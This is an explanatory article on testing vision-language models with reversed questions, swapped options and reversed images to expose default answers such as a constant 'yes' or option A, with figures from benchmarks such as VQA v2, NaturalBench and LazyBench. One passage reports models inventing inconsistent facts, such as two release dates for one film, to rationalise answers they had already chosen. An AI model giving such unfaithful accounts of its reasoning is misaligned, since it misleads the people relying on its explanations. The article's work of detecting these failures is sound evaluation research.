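# Reversed questions as a test for default answers in vision-language models

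## What a default answer is and how a good score can hide it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and replies in text. Researchers test VLMs on questions with an answer key, and a model can score well while giving much the same reply whatever the picture contains. That reply is its default answer, which may be "yes", "near", "forward" or option A.

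A reversed question tests for default answers. The tester asks "Is the cup left of the plate?" and then, about the same picture, "Is the cup right of the plate?" The correct answer differs between the two questions, so a model that replies "yes" to both gets one wrong.

### From picture to score

Most VLMs have three parts (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted patches and the question as one sequence. Vo's introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the language model the main "reasoning engine" of the system.

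The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the language model picks the most probable next token given the image, the question and the answer so far. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the image has much influence on the answer. The language model has learned from text which words tend to follow which questions, and the standard training objective has no term that rewards it for preserving what the image showed.

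Picking the most probable token also turns a weak leaning into a constant answer. Suppose a model cannot tell left from right in a set of pictures and gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49% each time. It will answer "yes" for every picture.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of the model's answers that match the key. Accuracy does not measure how the model arrived at those answers.

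### Four sources of a correct answer

The tester hopes the model answers by seeing, which means taking the answer from the part of the image that settles the question. "Seeing" is shorthand here and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. Correct answers can also come from three other sources.

A default answer can come from a content prior, an expectation about the world, learned in training, that can supply an answer without the image. For example, "yellow" is nearly always right for the colour of a banana. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers to look through 24 similar photographs for one that would change the answer to a question, and the banana question is their example of one for which workers found no such photograph. A content prior can also work through the image. *CounterCount* (2026), on how VLMs count the attributes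 of familiar subjects, found that recognising the subject prompts models to recall the usual number, and that blurring the picture moved replies away from that number. Such a model uses the image to identify the subject but not to count its attributes.

Expectations stated in the prompt similarly influence answers. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested this with medical images. The researchers told models that the anatomy was probably atypical, named an atypical answer, and asked for a different one only if there was direct visual evidence. The accuracy gap between typical and atypical images reversed. The named answer was correct for every atypical image, so a model could improve its accuracy on those images by copying it.

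A default answer has no such tie to the subject of the picture. Some defaults appear across a whole test, and others appear only on one kind of question. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduced BedBench, a benchmark of thirteen tasks, most of them about computer-generated objects built from cubes. It also retested three of its models without the pictures. When asked to count an object's visible floors, all three answered 3 every time, which was correct for 43% of the objects.

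The last type is the random guess, which favours no option and is right half the time on a yes/no question. A model's probabilities can help distinguish a guess from a preference. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes giving a model a blank image and checking how it spreads probability over the options. The researchers treat the reply as a prior if one option gets far more probability than the rest, and treat a correct reply as luck if the spread is fairly even. The test is less useful for separating a content prior from a default, because a model that just favours option A will also produce an uneven spread.

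### The arithmetic of a constant answer

If "yes" is the correct answer to 80 of 100 yes/no questions, a model that always replies "yes" scores 80%. On a balanced set, with 50 of each answer, the same model scores 50%. A model that guesses at random scores about 50% on both sets. Balancing removes the unearned 30 points, but the score then can't distinguish a model that always gives the same reply from one that guesses at random.

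The point holds for any way of ignoring the image. Let *p* be the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and let *q* be the share of "yes" replies from a model that pays no attention to the picture or to what the question asks. Its expected accuracy is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When *p* is one half, this comes to one half for every value of *q*.

Real models usually answer some questions from the image and others by default. Suppose a model sees the answer to a share *s* of the questions and replies "yes" to the rest, and "yes" is correct for a share *p* of each group. Its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. If *p* is 80%, a model that sees the answer to only 25% of the questions scores 85%. On a balanced set, where *p* is 50%, it would score 62.5%.

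One BedBench task asks whether an object has a column taller than a given height, and one of the two answers is correct for 77% of the objects. Without pictures, Qwen3.5-27B gave that answer every time and scored 77%, while Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the other answer every time and scored 23%. All three models repeated a single answer, so the 54-point gap reflects how often each answer was correct. In a multiple-choice version of another task, the researchers deliberately put the correct answer third on every question. Gemma4-31B, again without pictures, chose the third option every time and scored 100%, compared with 78% when it had the pictures.

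Testers can guard against this by publishing the best constant score, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent correct answer. Averaged over BedBench's tasks, the best constant score is 36.7%, while the strongest model scores 51.5% and people score 70.0%. A model that exactly matches the constant score may be giving the same answer every time, but it could also reach that score with varied answers. On BedBench's symmetry task, where always answering "false" scores 58%, the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families both averaged 58.0% with the pictures in view. Testers would have to check the individual replies to know whether these models always answered "false".

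An uneven answer key also distorts comparisons between questions. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) asked a series of questions meant to get harder. Giving the same answer every time could score at most 27.5% on the fourth question and 41.4% on the fifth, and every model's raw accuracy rose between the two. The fifth question therefore looked easier than the fourth until the researchers corrected for the constant-answer score.

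### The 2016 evidence

These worries are older than today's VLMs. In the mid-2010s, much of the work on visual question answering used one dataset, VQA, with about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 questions. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, and people tend to ask whether there is a clock tower when there is one. As a result, Goyal and colleagues found, a model that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% without using the photograph. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many".

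No single answer scored well across the whole dataset, and answering "yes" to every question scored only 27%. The defaults that worked were specific to a type of question, and a model could learn them from the wording. A model given only the question, without the image, scored 48%, while the best model in the comparison that used the image scored 60%. Goyal and colleagues responded by finding, for almost every question, a second, similar image with a different answer.

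Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, took the 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 different images, such as "How many zebras?", and counted how often a model gave its most common answer to each. An early design, which compressed the whole image into one summary, gave the same answer on at least half the images for 56% of the questions. Two newer designs, which could weight particular regions of the image, did so for 42% and 40%.

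Some of that repetition was legitimate. If the correct answer to a question is "2" for most of its images, a model that answers every image correctly will also repeat itself. All three models scored above their own overall averages, by about 2, 3 and 13 points, on questions where they gave the same answer for between 50% and 55% of the images. Agrawal and colleagues traced this to the dataset. People had asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered in snow, so a model that always answered "snow" was always right. Counting repeated answers could show that a model was "stubborn", as they called it, but not which images it had answered without using the image.

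### One image, two questions

Reversal removes that ambiguity because a model that gives the same answer to both questions in a pair must get one wrong. Each pair has one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no", so the set is balanced for every picture and the tester can compare the two replies directly. The table shows the results to expect from each source if it worked alone. The last row assumes a content prior that happens to fit 80% of the pictures, such as an expectation that cups stand to the right of plates.

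| Source of the answers | Replies to the two questions | Single questions right | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Change, and match the picture | 100% | 100% |
| Always "yes" | The same | 50% | 0% |
| Random guess | Change half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Content prior | Change, and match the expectation | 80% | 80% |

Reversed questions give different scores to the always-yes model and the coin-flipper, which score the same on single questions. They do not detect a content prior, however. A model biased toward answering that the cup is on the right will deny that it is on the left and affirm that it is on the right, so it will pass without using the image in the four pictures out of five where the cup is on the right.

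Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, found signs of both problems. They tested 15 models on versions of 27 classic visual illusions, asking whether two targets in each image were the same and whether they were different. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the same reply to both questions in 46.8% of pairs. The researchers read this as fixation on one reply, but random guessing would produce matching replies in 50% of pairs, so it explains the figure about as well. It would be better evidence of a default if the matching replies were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

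OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, changed its reply in 92.3% of reversed question pairs. Both replies were right in 61.2% of pairs and both wrong in 31.1%. GPT-5 got both questions right 91.7% of the time on the classic illusions, but only 4.5% of the time on redrawn versions where the correct answers had swapped. Guessing would have produced 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model was giving the answers for the famous figures instead of the redrawn ones. Some of the fall may reflect harder pictures, since GPT-5 also dropped from 96.6% to 52.2% on matched drawings with the illusion taken out. Even so, the high score on the classic illusions doesn't show that GPT-5 was judging the images, because it could have answered from memory.

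### Reversed items in questionnaires

Long before vision-language models, psychologists had seen a similar tendency to say "yes" in people, which they call acquiescence. A questionnaire that measures an attitude by agreement gives a high score to anyone who tends to agree. One long dispute concerned the F scale, a measure of authoritarian attitudes. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes* (1956) suggested that the scale's correlations with dogmatism, xenophobia and much else might be due more to acquiescence than to the content of the items. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* listed scoring every item in the same direction as one weakness of such scales.

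The standard remedy is to reverse the wording of half the items. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* explains that a person who holds the attitude should then agree with one half and disagree with the other. On a five-point scale, someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on the regular items and 1 on the reversed items, because their scores are flipped. The average is 3, which a person with moderate views would also get. As with the balanced benchmark, the investigator has to check the individual replies to tell the two apart.

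Researchers still disagree about whether reversing questions is a good remedy for response bias. A 2013 paper, *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, argued that it is probably almost never a good one. *Measuring single constructs by single items* argued that balancing regular and reversed items cannot entirely remove acquiescence, partly because a negation may change how people respond, but does provide a rough measure of indiscriminate agreement. Agreeing with both versions of an item may also have another cause. *Double agreement with reversed items* (1970) mentions the psychologist Milton Rokeach's explanation that some people have only a weak need for logical consistency. Similarly, a VLM that replies "yes" to both versions may favour the word or may have failed to register that the question changed. Unlike an attitude scale, though, a VLM test has an answer key,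 because the picture settles which reply was wrong.

### Reversed instructions in perception experiments

Perception researchers reverse the instruction to find out whether people report what they see or merely favour one response. Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) tested whether attention makes things look stronger. While observers kept their eyes on a central point, a dot flashed on one side, and then a striped patch appeared on each side for 40 milliseconds. They reported the tilt of whichever patch looked higher in contrast. A patch with 3.5% contrast on the dot's side looked equal in contrast to a 6% patch on the other side.

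To test whether observers simply preferred the side with the dot, Carrasco and colleagues asked ten of them which patch looked *lower* in contrast. Such a preference would have led them to choose that side more often again, but they chose it less often. The control also dropped the question about tilt, so it was not a pure reversal. *Shape perception enhances perceived contrast* reports a cleaner reversal, in a test of whether a disk containing a recognisable shape looks brighter than a disk of random lines. Seven people who had judged which disk was brighter came back to judge which was darker. The shift in favour of the shape was 8.59% when they judged which was brighter and 8.11% when they judged which was darker, and nobody's effect changed direction.

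Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt replicated the attention result but disputed its interpretation. They proposed that with faint patches the dot led observers to *believe* that something had appeared on its side. In their experiments the effect disappeared at higher contrast, where Carrasco and colleagues had found it, and it was just as large when the dot came after the patches. The lower-contrast question cannot rule out this explanation. An observer who believes the patch beside the dot was stronger will pick it when asked for the higher contrast and avoid it when asked for the lower, just as if it had looked stronger.

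## Writing the reversed question

Suppose a photograph shows a cup and a plate on a table, with the cup to the left of the plate and closer to the camera. A tester can reverse the question "Is the cup left of the plate?" in several ways, and a default answer that is wrong for one version can be right for another.

Relation inversion replaces the relation with its opposite, so the second question is "Is the cup right of the plate?" *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this form to check whether a model flips its yes/no answer. A role swap keeps the relation and exchanges the objects, as in "Is the plate left of the cup?" The table also lists pairs that negate the question, ask for an object by name, or change the order of the options.

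| Change | First question | Second question | Correct replies | Default it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation inversion | Is the cup left of the plate? | Is the cup right of the plate? | Yes, no | The word "yes" or "no" |
| Role swap | Is the cup left of the plate? | Is the plate left of the cup? | Yes, no | "Yes" or "no", or a preference for affirming "left" |
| Both at once | Is the cup left of the plate? | Is the plate right of the cup? | Yes, yes | A preference for affirming "left", but not a constant "yes" |
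| Negation | Is the cup left of the plate? | Is it false that the cup is left of the plate? | Yes, no | The word "yes" or "no" |
| Role swap, both relations offered | Is the cup nearer or farther than the plate? | Is the plate nearer or farther than the cup? | Nearer, farther | The meaning "near" |
| Opposite comparative | Which is closer, the cup or the plate? | Which is farther, the cup or the plate? | Cup, plate | An object, such as the cup |
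| Swapped options | Where is the cup? A. Left of the plate. B. Right of it. | Where is the cup? A. Right of the plate. B. Left of it. | A, B | A position, such as A |

The negated question begins with "Is it false that..." because this wording, though clumsy, has only one correct reply. If someone asks "Is the cup not left of the plate?", a reply of "no" could mean either that the cup isn't on the left or that it is.

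### What each form catches

Relation inversion and role swap both turn a "yes" into a "no", but they catch different errors. Suppose a model affirms any claim that something is on the left and denies any claim that something is on the right. It passes the relation inversion on this picture without using the image. It fails the role swap, because it also affirms that the plate is left of the cup. Another model might ignore the relation word and treat every question as asking whether the first object is on the left. That model passes the role swap and fails the inversion.

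| Rule the model follows | Cup left of plate? | Cup right of plate? | Plate left of cup? | Plate right of cup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Always says "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affirms "left", denies "right" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Overlooks the relation word | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each of the three faulty rules gets two of the four questions right, so a tester needs the pattern of replies to tell them apart. A model that says "yes" to the first wording and "no" to everything else gets the first three questions right and fails only the last, which makes both changes. A model that relies on a content prior that cups stand to the left of plates still passes all four.

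A model that fails to identify which object the question is about can give the same replies as one that prefers "left", so a failed role swap doesn't establish that the model prefers "left".

A question can offer both relations as options instead of asking for "yes" or "no". Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, ask "Is X to the left or right of Y?" and then swap X and Y while keeping the options in the same order. They also tested language models on written descriptions of simple scenes. The two Vicuna models, which some older LLaVA VLMs use as their language model, nearly always answered "left" or "above". These two models scored 50% on single questions and 0% on role-swapped pairs.

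In the example question, "left" also comes before "right", so a preference for the first option would produce the same "left" replies. Asking "right or left" would distinguish this from a preference for "left" itself. Synonyms can similarly show whether a model favours a word or its meaning. A preference for "nearer" should persist when the options become "in front" and "behind" only if the model favours the meaning.

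Questions with named answers have the same ambiguity. A model that answers "the cup" to both "Which is closer, the cup or the plate?" and "Which is farther, the cup or the plate?" may favour cups, favour the first object listed, or treat "farther" as "closer". Listing the plate first tests the second explanation.

### Verdict, word and position

A model may reply "yes" to both questions in a pair because it tends to affirm whatever a question asks, because it favors the word "yes", or, if the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", because it favors the option listed first.

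In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty moral dilemmas, using about 1.35 million text-only prompts. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed one. Each version appeared with "yes" first and with "no" first.

Huang measured how much more often a model endorsed a course when "yes" was the endorsing reply than when "no" was. For the cup, the equivalent is how often the model places it on the left when the question says "left", minus how often it does so when the question says "right". A model whose judgment doesn't depend on the wording gets 0, and a model that always says "yes" gets 1. Call the result *d*₁ when "yes" comes first and *d*₂ when "no" comes first. Then

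word effect = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

position effect = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

Changing the order of the options reverses the effect of position but not the effect of the word, so averaging the two results cancels the position effect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had the largest bias in the usual order, at −0.91. The word contributed −0.70 and position −0.21, so the model was biased toward "no" and toward the option listed last.

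The word effect still includes the effect of the verdict, because "yes" always affirms. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B. For the cup, A could mean "it is" and B "it is not", or the reverse, and either meaning could come first. Two questions, two letter assignments and two orders make eight prompts for each picture.

With neutral labels, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for affirming (+0.04). By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had a bias of only −0.08 on the ordinary yes/no test but favored the affirmative option by +0.42 when the labels were letters. This preference recurred with other sets of labels. Huang concludes that a yes/no reversal can miss such a preference. The reason is unclear from these figures. A bias toward the word "no" may have cancelled the preference in the yes/no version, or the preference may arise only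 when the model has to match labels to verdicts.

The size of these effects may not carry over to VLMs, because the study used no pictures and moral dilemmas have no answer key. The biases vanished on dilemmas where a model strongly favored one option, and were largest where it was almost undecided. If VLMs behave similarly, pairs about obvious scenes will miss default answers that appear on harder ones.

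### A default for option A

Models can also default to a particular letter on multiple-choice questions. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and now outdated open model. Their benchmark, LazyBench, has 101 images, each with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question with three options, a short-answer question and a request for a description. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.21% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the correct option was A, and 3.2% when it was B. Its overall score was 33.66%, about what guessing would achieve. Most of the other models scored about the same regardless of which option was correct.

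Swapping the options exposes this default but doesn't explain it, because the model could be defaulting to the letter A or to the first option in the list. Labelling the first option B would show which one it is.

LLaVA-1.5-7B also had a default answer to yes/no questions. The correct answer to every yes/no question in the main set was "no", so the researchers wrote a converse question for each image, whose correct answer was "yes". They also wrote an irrelevant question for each image, whose correct answer was "no". The model answered "yes" to all of these questions, so it scored 100% on the converse ones and 0% on the irrelevant ones.

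A request for a free description gives the model no option to favour. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly described the relevant detail for 84.16% of LazyBench's images but answered only 60.40% of the yes/no questions correctly. This gap is probably wider because the researchers selected images on which the closely related GPT-4V had failed the yes/no question. Even so, adding "Where is the cup in relation to the plate?" to a reversed pair takes little effort. Someone then has to interpret the reply, which seems manageable. When Huang let models state their moral decisions in their own words, two other models from different families interpreted the decision the same way in 99.3% of the replies.

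### Making sure that one answer is "yes" and the other "no"

A reversed pair works only if the correct answer to exactly one of its questions is "yes". A cup can't be both left and right of a plate, but it can be neither. If the plate is directly behind the cup, the correct answer to both questions is "no", and a model that answers both correctly will appear to favour "no".

Some measures of consistency don't allow for this possibility. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) treats a model as consistent when its probability of accepting "to the left" equals its probability of rejecting "to the right". In its test, one object moves in a circle around another. When the moving object is directly in front of the central one, a model could reasonably reject both descriptions, but the measure would count this as an inconsistency.

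Testers usually prevent ties by requiring a minimum difference. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used text-only questions comparing facts about places, people, books and films. They required at least two years between release dates and at least one degree of latitude or longitude between cities. They also excluded the easiest comparisons by limiting the difference to a quarter of the property's full range. A tester working with pictures could similarly make the gap between the objects large enough to see but small enough to be difficult.

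A sufficient gap doesn't guarantee that the model compares the two objects. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) considers a model that reports which half of the picture an object is in. If the cup and the plate are both in the left half, this model answers "left" for each of them. The role swap then makes it look as if the model has a default, although it used the image to answer a different question. The same model would pass if the objects were on opposite sides of the midline, so a test set needs both arrangements.

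Role swaps also require a relation that has a direction. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) included relations such as "parent of" and excluded symmetric ones such as "neighboring country", where swapping the two names does not change the meaning. In questions about pictures, "next to" and "touching" are also symmetric.

Vague relations are a problem because they leave a gap between the opposites. A cup at arm's length from a plate may be neither "near" it nor "far" from it. "Is the cup nearer to the plate than the bowl is?" has a clearer answer. But even precise comparisons can be disputed. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the example they print it reasoned correctly from the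 hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it said "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example they print for this question, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places so far apart. That answer is wrong, because latitude alone determines which place is further south. A tester could avoid the dispute by choosing places at nearly the same longitude.

Left and right depend on whose viewpoint the question assumes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Spatial Relations through Constraint-Aware Prompting* (2025) reports an error about a building and a horse, where the intended answer depended on the horse's own left and right. If the horse faces the camera, its left is the viewer's right. A model that consistently uses the viewer's left and right would then get both questions in a pair wrong, giving a different reply to each. A mistaken content prior would produce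 the same pattern.

A role swap can change the viewpoint between the two questions. Suppose Ann and Ben stand side by side, facing opposite ways, with Ben on Ann's left. Ann is then also on Ben's left, so the correct answer to both "Is Ben on Ann's left?" and "Is Ann on Ben's left?" is "yes". Dropping the possessives and adding "as seen in the picture" keeps the viewpoint the same in both questions.

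A question can presuppose something false. If the picture contains no plate, "no" is a defensible answer to both "left of the plate?" and "right of the plate?" When Arcuschin and colleagues classified the replies, they counted a "no" as "unknown" if the model went on to object that one of the things didn't exist, and they separately marked any "no" based on the two values being equal.

### Filtering pairs in bulk

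A tester can check a hundred pairs by eye, but larger sets need automatic filters. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) built *NegVQA*, a test of negation, from 9,018 multiple-choice questions about images. They prompted GPT-4o to insert a negation with as few changes as possible, leave background information alone, and reject any question it couldn't sensibly negate, such as "Find the value of x". GPT-4o classified 7,379 questions (82%) as negatable.

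Negating a question with several options usually creates several correct answers. If one of four people wrote a book, the other three are all correct answers to "Who did not write this book?" Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the original correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and reversed which of them counted as correct. This leaves a single correct answer, but random guessing now scores 50% on average instead of 25%. They also tested models on two-option versions of the original questions, and every model family did better on these than on the negated ones.

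The researchers checked 100 of the negated questions by hand and found 97 correct. At that rate, about 220 of the 7,379 would be faulty, which matters little for a large drop in score but could matter for a small difference between two models.

Arcuschin and colleagues filtered their text-only questions in two stages. GPT-4o first judged whether each question had more than one reasonable interpretation. It then judged whether giving the same answer to the question and its role-swapped version would be a contradiction. This left 4,834 pairs. To test the filter, one of the researchers labelled 400 newly generated questions without knowing the filter's results. The filter had removed 45 of the 56 questions that the researcher found ambiguous, along with 73 clear ones. An estimated 2% of the pairs that pass the filter are still ambiguous (95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%).

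The study used these pairs to examine chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before its answer. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair if three conditions held:

- its two questions differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned toward "yes" or toward "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of that type;
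- the less accurate question was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget, had the lowest, at 0.04%, or two pairs. In many flagged pairs, the written reasoning for each question looked sound on its own, but the model had changed the facts between the two, for instance by giving the same film two release dates. The researchers take this as evidence that models settle on an answer first and then find reasons for it. They acknowledge that a change of wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts.

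Ambiguous reversed questions can make models look more inconsistent than they are, and this accounted for some of the inconsistency first measured. Five rounds of inspection removed sources of ambiguity that had gone unnoticed, and the range of rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. The 2% of pairs that remained ambiguous could in principle account for every flagged pair in the nine models and settings with rates below 2%, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. Vagueness about distant places didn't explain that model's result either, since its rate was still 9.06% on a new set of places with nearly matching longitudes or latitudes.

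Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, state a general rule for when a reversal applies. Their system, SAGE, uses reversals to train VLMs, so an invalid one would teach the model a wrong answer. Each reversal has three parts: a change to the input, a matching change to the answer, and the set of cases in which the two agree. If *a*(*x*) is the correct answer to a picture and question *x*, *T* is the change to the input and *F* is the change to the answer, then every case in the set must satisfy

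*a*(*T*(*x*)) = *F*(*a*(*x*)).

For relation inversion, *F* swaps "yes" and "no". A picture with the plate directly behind the cup does not satisfy the equation, so it falls outside the set. SAGE allows a question to be negated only if its answer is clearly one of two, or if it is a multiple-choice question that still has exactly one correct option after negation. NegVQA's questions meet the second condition only because the researchers cut the options to two.

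The rule also covers combined changes. Applying *F* twice restores the original answer, so relation inversion and role swap together leave "yes" as "yes". The second change must be valid for the question produced by the first. SAGE also has the model propose new reversals, but only 88% of them were valid, so automatically written reversals still need checking.

### Questions that entail one another

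Some questions have no clear opposite. "Is the speaker over 13?" could become "Is the speaker under 13?", but then the answer for a speaker who is exactly 13 depends on how one reads "over". A tester can instead ask two questions where a "yes" to one entails a "yes" to the other. Anyone over 18 is also over 13, so a model's answers are contradictory if it answers "no" to "over 13?" and "yes" to "over 18?".

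In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked models both questions about the same recordings of children's speech, and about transcripts of some of them. Of 8,340 pairs of replies, 264 (3.2%) were contradictory in this way. The contradictions appeared in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test condition.

Entailment is a weaker test than reversal because it rules out only one of the four possible pairs of replies. A model that always says "yes" or always says "no" never contradicts itself. In this study every speaker was under 13, so a model that always said "no" would also have scored 100%, as the researchers point out. The low rate of contradiction is therefore poor evidence that the models were judging age.

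Two questions with different thresholds can do much of what a reversal does if the true value lies between the thresholds. If a speaker is 15, the correct answers are "yes" to "over 13?" and "no" to "over 18?", so a model that always gives the same answer gets one of them wrong. Similarly, if a picture shows four cups on a table, a tester can ask "Are there more than three cups?" and "Are there more than five?"

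As a further check, Stewart and colleagues asked each model an open question, which was to estimate the speaker's age in years. On short clips of spontaneous speech, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni answered that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of the clips but estimated an age over 13 for only 8.9%. On short transcripts the mismatch was reversed. Its average estimate for children aged about 8 to 11 was 22.4 years, yet it answered "yes" to "over 13?" only 1.2% of the time. Some of this is random variation between attempts, but the researchers argue that randomness can't explain a 30-point gap or its change of direction. A tester who had asked only the yes/no question about the transcripts would have concluded that Nemotron identified children almost perfectly.

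## Checking that the answer depends on the image

Suppose a photograph shows a meadow under the sky. A tester asks "Is the sky above the grass?" and then "Is the grass above the sky?" A model relying on the content prior that sky is above grass would answer "yes" and then "no" for any picture. Both answers are correct for this photograph, so the reversed question can't detect the prior.

The tester therefore has to change the picture too. Image reversal means asking the same question about a second picture for which the opposite answer is correct. Here the tester can turn the photograph upside down and add "in the picture" to both questions, so that "above" means higher in the frame.

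### Two pictures and two questions

Two pictures and two questions make a group of four combinations. The table shows how five kinds of model would answer, the fifth of which responds only to whether the picture is the right way up.

| Model | Upright: sky above grass? | Upright: grass above sky? | Inverted: sky above grass? | Inverted: grass above sky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
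| Always says "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expects sky above grass | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Flips a coin | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Checks only which way up the picture is | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A model that always answers yes gets one question wrong on each picture, so it passes neither question pair. A model that answers from what pictures usually show passes the pair on the upright picture but gets both questions wrong on the inverted one. A model that guesses at random gets all four answers right one time in 16, so a tester needs several groups of four questions to rule out luck.

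Image reversal alone would detect both the always-yes model and the model that relies on a content prior, since each gives the same answer to both pictures. The tester still needs the reversed question to detect the model in the last row, which answers "Is the sky above the grass?" correctly for both pictures but ignores the question's wording.

The two pictures should differ as little as possible apart from the spatial relation. For left and right, a tester can mirror the photograph if it contains no writing or anything else that looks wrong in reverse. Mirroring leaves near and far unchanged, so for those the tester must move the objects and take a second photograph.

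### From VQA v2 to NaturalBench

Image reversal became a standard part of testing with VQA v2, a dataset that Goyal and colleagues built after finding that models could answer many questions from the wording alone. It pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, which balances every question separately. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because a model could still learn which answer usually goes with a particular wording. In the original data, "yes" was correct for 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing".

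The pairing nearly doubled the dataset, to about 1.1 million combinations of picture and question, but workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. When other workers answered the questions for the new pictures, the most common answer matched the original answer in about 9% of cases.

Models trained on the old data did worse on the new, balanced data. The winner of a 2016 competition fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and a model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. After training on the balanced data, the two models scored 59.1% and 43.0%, so the advantage of seeing the picture grew from 12 points to 16. The question-only model could still reach 43% because these scores counted each question separately. It could not answer both halves of a true pair correctly, since it received the same input for each.

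*NaturalBench* (2024) added a second question and a score for each group of four combinations of photograph and question. To find difficult pictures, the researchers used models such as CLIP, which rates how well a caption fits an image, and searched captioned photographs for pairs that the models matched to the wrong captions. They gave both captions to ChatGPT and asked for one question with the answer "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. They kept a question only if two people agreed on the answer. The English set has 1,900 groups, or 7,600 combinations, and some of the questions are multiple-choice.

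The second question isn't always a strict reversal. One question might ask whether the dog is running and the other whether it is lying down. The answers still alternate, which is enough to keep a model from doing well without the images. The researchers trained the language model GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the images, and it did no better than chance on the other half. With the same training, it scored well above chance on earlier benchmarks.

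The table gives results for people and for five of the 55 models tested. The last column is each model's single-question accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the share of groups that would have all four answers right if the model's errors fell at random.

| | Single questions right | Same question, both pictures right | Same picture, both questions right | All four right | All four right if errors fell at random |
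|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 12.7% | 20.5% |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Coin-flipping | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

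BLIP-2, the oldest model here, did worse than random guessing at getting all four answers right, although it did better on single questions. Repeated answers explain this, because a model that repeats itself within a group always gets some answers wrong. Nearly every model was also worse at answering the same question correctly for two pictures than at answering two questions correctly about the same picture. The researchers attribute this mainly to models giving the same answer whichever picture they receive.

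This sign of default answers almost disappears for o3, the strongest model in the comparison. Its group score is about what scattered errors would produce, since a single wrong answer fails a whole group. The 45% of groups it fails are therefore weak evidence of a default answer. Some of those failures could still come from defaults, because errors tend to cluster in difficult groups. This leaves more of the other groups fully correct and raises the score, which could mask the effect of defaults.

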